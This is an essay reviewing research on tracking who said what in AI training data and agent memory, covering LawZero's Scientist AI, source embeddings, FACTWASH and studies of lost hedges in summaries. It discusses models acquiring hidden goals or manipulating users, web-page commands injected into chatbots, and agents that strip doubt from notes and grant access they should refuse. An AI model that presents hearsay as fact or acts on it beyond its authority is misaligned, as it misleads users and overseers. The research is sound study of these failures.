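### Rewriting each claim

LawZero proposes labeling individual claims by rewriting the training text. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues distinguish "Newton has an apple" from "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". The first is a statement about the world, while the second is a communication act, a record that somebody said something, stored with details such as the speaker and the date.

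LawZero calls this rewriting contextualization and the planned system Scientist AI. At its centre is a predictor, *Q*, which receives a statement *y* and some background *x* and returns a probability. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the predictor might assign 0.05. The training target is

*Q*(*y* | *x*) ≈ P(*y* | *x*, *D*),

where *D* is the whole collection of rewritten records. The right-hand side is the probability that Bayes' rule would give, starting from a broad range of possible explanations of the world. The predictor would therefore have to estimate whether a popular myth is true, not how likely people are to repeat it.

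Nobody can calculate that probability exactly for a large body of text, so Bengio and colleagues propose to approximate it:

1. Software turns a source into a record, such as "The Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards."
2. A component called the Explainer lists statements that might explain the record. The list has to include the claim itself, that the Earth is accelerating upwards. It can also include others, for example that the society's members are mistaken.
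3. The predictor estimates how probable each statement is. Training adjusts these estimates so that they explain the records and fit together.
4. Users later ask about the claim in its plain form, not about what somebody would say.

LawZero puts known facts (measurements, proofs and program outputs) into the data in the plain form, "X is true", to show the predictor what that form means. Without these examples, the predictor might learn that "X is true" means "most people accept X", which would also explain many records at once. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem when probes trained without labels picked up the opinion of Alice, a character in the prompts.

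However, Bengio acknowledged in the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that known facts would provide little training data, which is why the Explainer has to consider the truth of every claim. He also could not completely rule out that the meaning of unobserved statements would drift during training. The risk is probably highest in subjects such as history and politics, where few claims can be measured or proved.

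The bridge sentence would become a record that the *Herald* reported the mayor's words on 3 March. Applying the rule about explanations at each level gives three further statements to estimate: the mayor said this, the engineer told her so, and the bridge is unsafe. Suppose the newspaper certainly quoted the mayor correctly, and there is an 80 percent chance that the engineer said it. Suppose also that the bridge is 90 percent likely to be unsafe if the engineer said so and 10 percent likely otherwise. The probability that it is unsafe is then

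0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

If the engineer convincingly denies saying it, the probability drops to 0.1, but the *Herald* keeps its reputation because it quoted the mayor accurately. A model that had stored only "source: *Valley Herald*" might wrongly treat the newspaper as less reliable.

### The 2026 safety argument

LawZero chose this design mainly for safety. People often express goals in what they write, and a model that imitates their text might acquire some of those goals. The predictor would only have to explain why people express them. Its training also must not reward or penalise it for the effects of its answers in the world, so it would have no direct incentive to manipulate anyone.

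Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the risk of a specified harm too far even when a safety filter checks its answers:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they fit the data. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. The proof is short, and the difficult part is showing that *C* and *R* are small.

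The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would usually require many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 10,000 harmful messages. If 1 percent of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But one misconception about mental health could cause thousands of these mistakes at once. The theorem does not assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally shown that *R* is small in any specific scenario.

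The bound also concerns hidden goals rather than accuracy, so a predictor could be safe in this sense and still be wrong about the bridge. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work in July, lists honest mistakes and deliberate misuse among the risks the argument does not cover.

The 2026 paper reports no trained predictor. It sets out requirements for the rewriting software but no finished algorithm. It also proposes experiments, such as checking whether a predictor responds differently to "X" and "someone claimed X". Fornasiere and colleagues say they are still building the system and plan to test each component at increasing scale. This design fits the argument for source tracking best but has the least experimental support.

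### Marking every token

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. A source embedding is a further list of numbers that shows which part of the input the token belongs to. The model adds the two:

input for a token = embedding of the token + embedding of its source.

Google's BERT, a language model from 2018, used this method to distinguish two passages of text. A chatbot could have separate source embeddings for the developer's instructions, the user's messages, retrieved documents and its own replies. Chatbots already receive markers at the start of each turn, but a source embedding would label every word. It also isn't part of the text, so a web page could not imitate it by including the words "the user says". Bengio makes a similar point about LawZero's design, which gives instructions and data different syntax, so a command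 on a web page counts only as a record that someone wrote it.

In the bridge sentence, one embedding could mark the reporter's words and another the engineer's. The words "an engineer had told her" are harder to label, because the reporter chose the wording but the claim is the mayor's. For indirect speech like this, the software would need separate labels for who wrote each word and who is making the claim. It would also need a list matching the labels to people, since a few embeddings aren't enough to identify every speaker in the training data.

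Source embeddings mainly help while the text is in the model's context. Like the labels on fine-tuning documents, they would probably have little lasting effect on the weights unless training also rewarded the model for answering questions about who said what.

### Cost and labelling errors

Adding website names to training data takes almost no extra work, because developers already have them. Generating labels can take a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues used a model with 8 billion weights to write a short topic for each document, which took about 1,500 GPU hours, roughly as much as pretraining their 1.6-billion-weight model.

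The relative cost falls as the trained model grows. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 operations per weight for each token, and training takes about 6. If the labelling model has *m* weights and the trained model has *n*, then

labelling cost / training cost ≈ 2*m* / 6*n* = *m* / 3*n*.

Labelling the training data with an 8-billion-weight model would add less than 1 percent to the compute needed to train a 400-billion-weight model. Rewriting every claim would take more compute, since the labeller would have to write the new text as well as read the old. LawZero's predictor also has to start from random weights, so developers could not save money by adapting an existing language model.

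Active indexing expanded a collection of 390 million tokens about eightfold, which would be impractical for a full pretraining collection of trillions. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only reliable sources, such as Wikipedia. That would add less text, but it would leave out the rumours and advertisements for which a record of the source matters most.

Cheap labelling models also make mistakes. Huang and colleagues discarded about 5 percent of one kind of synthetic example because the titles did not exist. That filter would not catch a real title attached to the wrong claim. GPT-4's trouble with counterspeech suggests a labeller would sometimes confuse quoting a claim with making it.

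Recording a rumour as a measurement is a worse labelling mistake than recording a measurement as somebody's claim, because the predictor then has to treat the rumour as certain instead of just losing some evidence. Bengio and colleagues therefore make communication acts the default and suggest further checks for suspicious records.

### Anonymous and copied text

A label for an anonymous post can still record that somebody wrote it on a particular website, and usually the date. This may be enough to learn how reliable the site is, but not whether ten posts came from ten different people.

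Copied text causes the same difficulty. If forty websites reprint the *Herald*'s story, their addresses identify forty publishers but not the one engineer who is the source for them all. Huang and colleagues merged near-duplicate documents so that each had one stable title. This stops copies from being counted more than once, but it also discards the record of who copied whom. A rewritten version of the story could still pass as a new document.

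Fornasiere and colleagues argue that flooding the internet with "the Earth is flat" would only teach their system more about the people who say so. That holds if the system can detect that the posts have a common origin. If it treats a thousand accounts as a thousand independent sources, it will still be overconfident, as in the earlier worked example, even when each post is labelled correctly.

### Privacy

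A detailed record of who said what also records people's opinions, and would make it easier to use a model to find out what a private person wrote on a forum years ago. Mayor Ruiz was speaking publicly, but the engineer may not have expected the warning to appear in a newspaper.

Developers could replace names with codes. The results with random strings suggest that labels don't have to be readable to affect learning, so a model might still learn that one code belongs to a reliable source. But a code that connects all of a person's posts can reveal who they are, and a new code for each post would hide that person's track record. Using codes for private individuals and names for institutions and public figures seems a reasonable compromise, although someone would have to decide who counts as public.

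### Who decides what counts as fact?

Unlike identifiers and website names, LawZero's design requires someone to decide what is true, and its examples are not quite consistent. Bengio said in the talk that even claims in scientific papers should count as communication acts. *The Case for Scientist AI*, however, lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. That claim is true, but it is a conclusion from many studies, not a measurement.

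Measurements need judgement too. LawZero gives the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 as another example of a fact. Somebody chose where to put the thermometers and how to deal with missing readings. The predictor would normally receive the published figure, which is a report by a weather service.

Bengio and colleagues leave some of these decisions to the designers of the rewriting software. This gives the designers considerable power, because the predictor can weigh evidence against a claim but has to treat a recorded fact as true. A short list of facts, open to outside inspection, would limit that power but give the predictor fewer examples of what "true" means. Developers could test how much the choice matters by moving disputed entries, such as the one about smoking, from facts to claims, retraining a small predictor and comparing its answers.

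## Do attribution and doubt survive summarising and storage?

Even if a model keeps track of who said what, that information can be lost when software condenses a claim to save space. Many AI agents keep notes between conversations, which a language model writes by shortening what users say. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is told "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". Its memory system records that Alice "was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026", and a later step uses that note to give Alice access she should not have.

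Kwon calls this factwashing. The note keeps the claim but no longer shows who made it, how sure they were or when it held. The remark didn't say that Alice had become an administrator, so Kwon isn't quite right that nothing in the example is hallucinated. But the shorter note "Alice was promoted this morning" would also be factwashing, and it adds nothing to the remark.

Strictly speaking, "someone said Alice was promoted" doesn't imply that she was, so a careful check should also reject the shorter note "Alice was promoted". In practice, factuality scores mostly measure whether the content matches the source. Kwon asked two Claude models whether each of 44 stored notes would mislead a later reader. A human labeller had judged 20 of the notes misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 30 percent of these and Claude Sonnet 5 caught half. One reason the models gave for passing the others was that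 the note kept the "core fact".

### Detecting the loss with word lists

FACTWASH is also the name of a program that checks notes before an agent stores them. It matches each sentence of a note to the source sentence that shares the most content words with it. It then looks for words such as "not", "probably" or "said" that appear in the source but have no equivalent in the note. If no source sentence matches, the program reports that it can't check the note.

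Kwon tested the word lists on 105,596 sentences from biomedical papers, encyclopedia articles and news, in which other researchers had marked the relevant words. In the table, precision is the share of the program's detections that were right, and recall is the share of marked cases it found. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| What the list detects | Precision | Recall | F1 |
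| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Conditions ("if") | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Hedges | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

English has a small set of common words for negation, so a list of them can be nearly complete. Kwon searched half of the documents for missing terms and tested the longer lists on the other half. Adding three terms raised recall for negation from 0.88 to 0.94, and no further candidates were good enough to add. The same search raised recall for attribution only from 0.42 to 0.49.

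In a harder test, Kwon added forty terms drawn from a set of unusual phrasings. Recall on that set rose from 25 to 92 percent, but on a new set of unusual phrasings it was only 14 percent. The program missed phrasings such as "overheard", "scuttlebutt" and "my sense is". A list of Tariana's evidential endings, by contrast, could be complete.

A language model can find some of what the lists miss. Kwon gave Claude Haiku 4.5 one sentence at a time and asked whether the sentence expressed doubt and whether it attributed the claim to anyone. The model had to quote the words that did so, and the program discarded any answer whose quotation wasn't in the sentence. On 200 sentences for each task, recall rose from 62 to 79 percent for hedges and from 45 to 60 percent for attribution, with almost no loss of precision.

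In the released program, however, the model can only cancel warnings, so it reduces false alarms but doesn't catch more bad notes. When Kwon let it add warnings to real notes, it added three, and all of them were wrong.

### How often does attribution disappear?

Kwon reports that the loss of attribution, doubt or similar qualifications accounted for 11 of the 20 bad notes (55 percent) from conversations containing hearsay, but only 2 of the 29 bad notes (7 percent) from business email. These numbers are small, and Kwon's next paper mistakenly describes the percentages as shares of all notes rather than of bad notes.

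The other 27 bad notes from email contained claims that the model had invented or inferred. One note said that Lynn works with Steve in logistics, but the sender only asked the two of them whether logistics could build a report. This is also a failure to track sources, because the note presents the model's guess as something stated in the email. Checking for lost hedges can't catch this kind of error, because the email never contained the claim, with or without a hedge.

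Only about 2 percent of the 94 usable notes in the email sample lost a qualification in a way that mattered. Kwon wrote the conversations to contain hearsay, so the 55 percent figure is probably too high for ordinary conversation. Kwon was also the only person who labelled the emails and, on relabelling 40 of them, gave the same label only 70 percent of the time.

In one test, mem0, a widely available memory product, received ten remarks containing doubtful hearsay and stored notes for eight of them. FACTWASH flagged five of those eight notes. It also wrongly flagged one of five notes from confident, well-sourced statements.

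### What the agent does with the note

Losing a hedge matters only if the hedge would have changed what happened next. An earlier paper, *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), tested this with an agent that decides whether to grant requests for access. The agent's notes falsely described Alice as an administrator, in various wordings. The table shows how often three of the five models granted access they should have refused. A model that treats the note as fact scores 81 percent.

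| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain statement | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "a user states" | 81% | 79% | 81% |
| Falsely credited to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "probably" | 0% | 40% | 24% |
| "rumor has it" | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| "a user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Kwon concludes that the agent responds to how confident the wording is, not to the source. The results for "a user states" and "a user thinks" support this, because both name the same source but only the second suggests doubt. "Reportedly" had little or no effect, so a note that preserves it may still lead to the wrong decision. In 18 of the 19 cases where Sonnet explained granting access on the basis of "reportedly", its explanation described the evidence as weak. The package-choosing agent described earlier similarly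 could identify who had made a claim but relied on it anyway. Only GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, largely avoided the problem, granting access in about 5 percent of cases with hearsay wordings.

When the agent could also consult a staff directory, the three models tested made no wrong grants. The directory was always right in this test, so the result doesn't show what happens when both sources are doubtful. Telling the note-writing model to preserve the speaker's doubt cut wrong grants from 45 to 10 percent, and the agent still acted on confident statements.

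### Labelled fields and brackets

Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, asked whether the format of a note affects what survives further shortening. The experiment used 60 invented claims on subjects including work projects, medicine and news. Each note gave the claim's source and certainty either in labelled fields or in brackets. In these formats, a note about the bridge would look like this:

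| Format | Note |
| --- | --- |
| Labelled fields | The bridge is closed / SOURCE: Maria / CERTAINTY: unconfirmed |
| Brackets | The bridge is closed (per Maria; unconfirmed) |

A model then compressed each note and seven unrelated ones into a single summary of at most 25 or 12 words. A separate run of the same model read only the summary and classified it by whether it presented the claim as established, presented it as qualified or left it out. Each format had 360 trials per model.

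| Result | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualification survived, labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Qualification survived, brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Claims that did better with fields / with brackets / equally well | 37 / 2 / 21 | 30 / 8 / 22 |

These rates look low partly because the models often dropped the whole claim, which is usually safer than storing it as fact. With the 25-word limit, Haiku kept 55 percent of the claims in labelled fields and 49 percent of those in brackets. Among the claims it kept, about 80 percent of those in labelled fields still had their qualification, compared with 43 percent of those in brackets.

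Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, publicly committed to a prediction and repeated the test on Haiku. The difference was 15.6 points, almost the same as before. The repeat matters because an earlier version with only ten claims had found a difference of 3.7 points, which led Kwon to conclude wrongly that Sonnet showed no effect.

Labelled fields differ from brackets in several ways, so Kwon ran an ablation, changing one feature at a time. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of qualifications that survived.

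| Change to the note | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding labels | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Removing the brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Using full sentences ("This came from Maria") | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence | +0.8 | −10.3 |

The irrelevant sentence made the bracketed note longer than the labelled one but didn't help on either model, so length can't explain the benefit of labels. It may not have done harm either, because the drop on Sonnet became a rise of 5.8 points when Kwon rescored the results with FACTWASH's word lists. Labels helped both models, but notes that used full sentences did about as well. Stating the source and doubt plainly therefore seems to matter, and labels are one way to do that. Labels also make it possible for a simple program to check whether the fields are present.

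The format worked less well when sources disagreed. In one of Kwon's examples, the sales team says the Helsinki office owns a client relationship, but the account plan lists Berlin as the owner. A single SOURCE field has to hold both accounts, so they are again compressed into the kind of aside that models tend to drop. On the seven claims of this type, labelled fields gave Sonnet almost no advantage. A separate field for each source might help, but Kwon hasn't tested this.

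Kwon compares the labelled fields to obligatory evidentials, because a writer can delete an optional word but not a required part of the grammar. The comparison fits the proposal better than the experiment, in which the model doing the compression could delete the fields and often did. A closer equivalent would be software that rejects any note, original or rewritten, with an empty SOURCE field. Even then, the model could fill in the field wrongly, just as a speaker can choose a false evidential.

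Kwon is an independent researcher whose three papers rely mainly on invented examples, and the labelled-field experiment used two models from a single company. The effect could be quite different in size in a memory system in real use.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a related design on a larger scale in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*. Their memory system is based on psychological research on source monitoring. It stores the original words separately from the claims drawn from them, and every claim must link to the words that support it. On a benchmark of 400 questions about long conversations, it scored 48.3, compared with 40.7 for the best rival. Its score for resolving contradictions was 32.3, against 20.6. The benchmark didn't measure whether hedges survived, but keeping the original words makes it possible to check.

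### Summaries of scientific papers

Scientific summaries can lose a different kind of qualification. "In this trial, patients who took the drug improved" tells readers what the evidence is, while "The drug is effective" presents a general fact. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it did any of three things that the original did not:

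- describe a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective";
- report a past result in the present tense;
- turn a finding into a recommendation.

The table shows how often this happened with 100 medical abstracts.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
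| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made the problem worse in most of the models where they tried it. They also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries by medical experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation. However, the experts were writing for other experts, so journalists might have done worse than they did.

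The researchers didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified, and they could count a change of tense alone as an overgeneralisation, so some of these changes are harmless. Others could affect treatment. In one trial, a diabetes drug beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people taking certain other treatments or none. In Llama's summary, the drug became "an effective and safe treatment option".

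One possible cause is that models overrate how convincing such general statements are. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models rated them more highly than laypeople or scientists did.

### Rewriting by more recent models

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on scientific findings and radiology reports. The models rewrote single sentences, and GPT-5.4-mini judged which version expressed more certainty. The table shows how often the largest model from each of three companies changed a sentence's level of certainty.

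| Model | Science news: more certain | Science news: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

In radiology, where the task was only to paraphrase, all three models added certainty more often than they removed it. In news writing, however, GPT-5.4 more often removed certainty. These judgements are noisy because the people who compared some of the pairs agreed only weakly with each other, though the automated judge agreed with the average human rating better than a typical individual did.

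Instructing models to preserve meaning and certainty, and not to invent anything, reduced changes in news writing from 64 to 42 percent, averaged over five smaller models. The remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often, which removes the overall bias, but a reader can still get a sentence that has become too confident.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found larger losses when models summarised whole clinical documents or rewrote them for patients. Across 1,200 documents, three models preserved the original level of certainty for only 34 to 46 percent of the conditions they still mentioned, and stated 38 to 45 percent as definite. About a third of the tracked phrases were denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so these figures don't measure doubt alone. BERTScore, a standard similarity score, stayed around 82 percent throughout, which again shows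 that such scores are poor at detecting lost qualifications. Telling the models to preserve uncertainty raised the best result to 63 percent.

When Du, Lu and Qu asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how much certainty a phrase expressed, it chose the right one of five levels 78 percent of the time, so a failure to understand hedges does not fully explain the models' difficulty.

Summarising may be especially likely to remove casual hedges. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), shortening the transcripts of Japanese medical videos mainly removed conversational expressions of doubt and left the formal ones. People often pass on hearsay in conversation, so the hedges they attach to it may be among the first removed.

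Repeated rewriting can make the loss worse. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase radiology sentences, 20 percent expressed more certainty than the original after one round and 40 percent did after five. Agents that pass results to each other may face the same problem. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that one agent may have several plausible answers but the next may accept only one, so the second agent receives no sign that there was any doubt.
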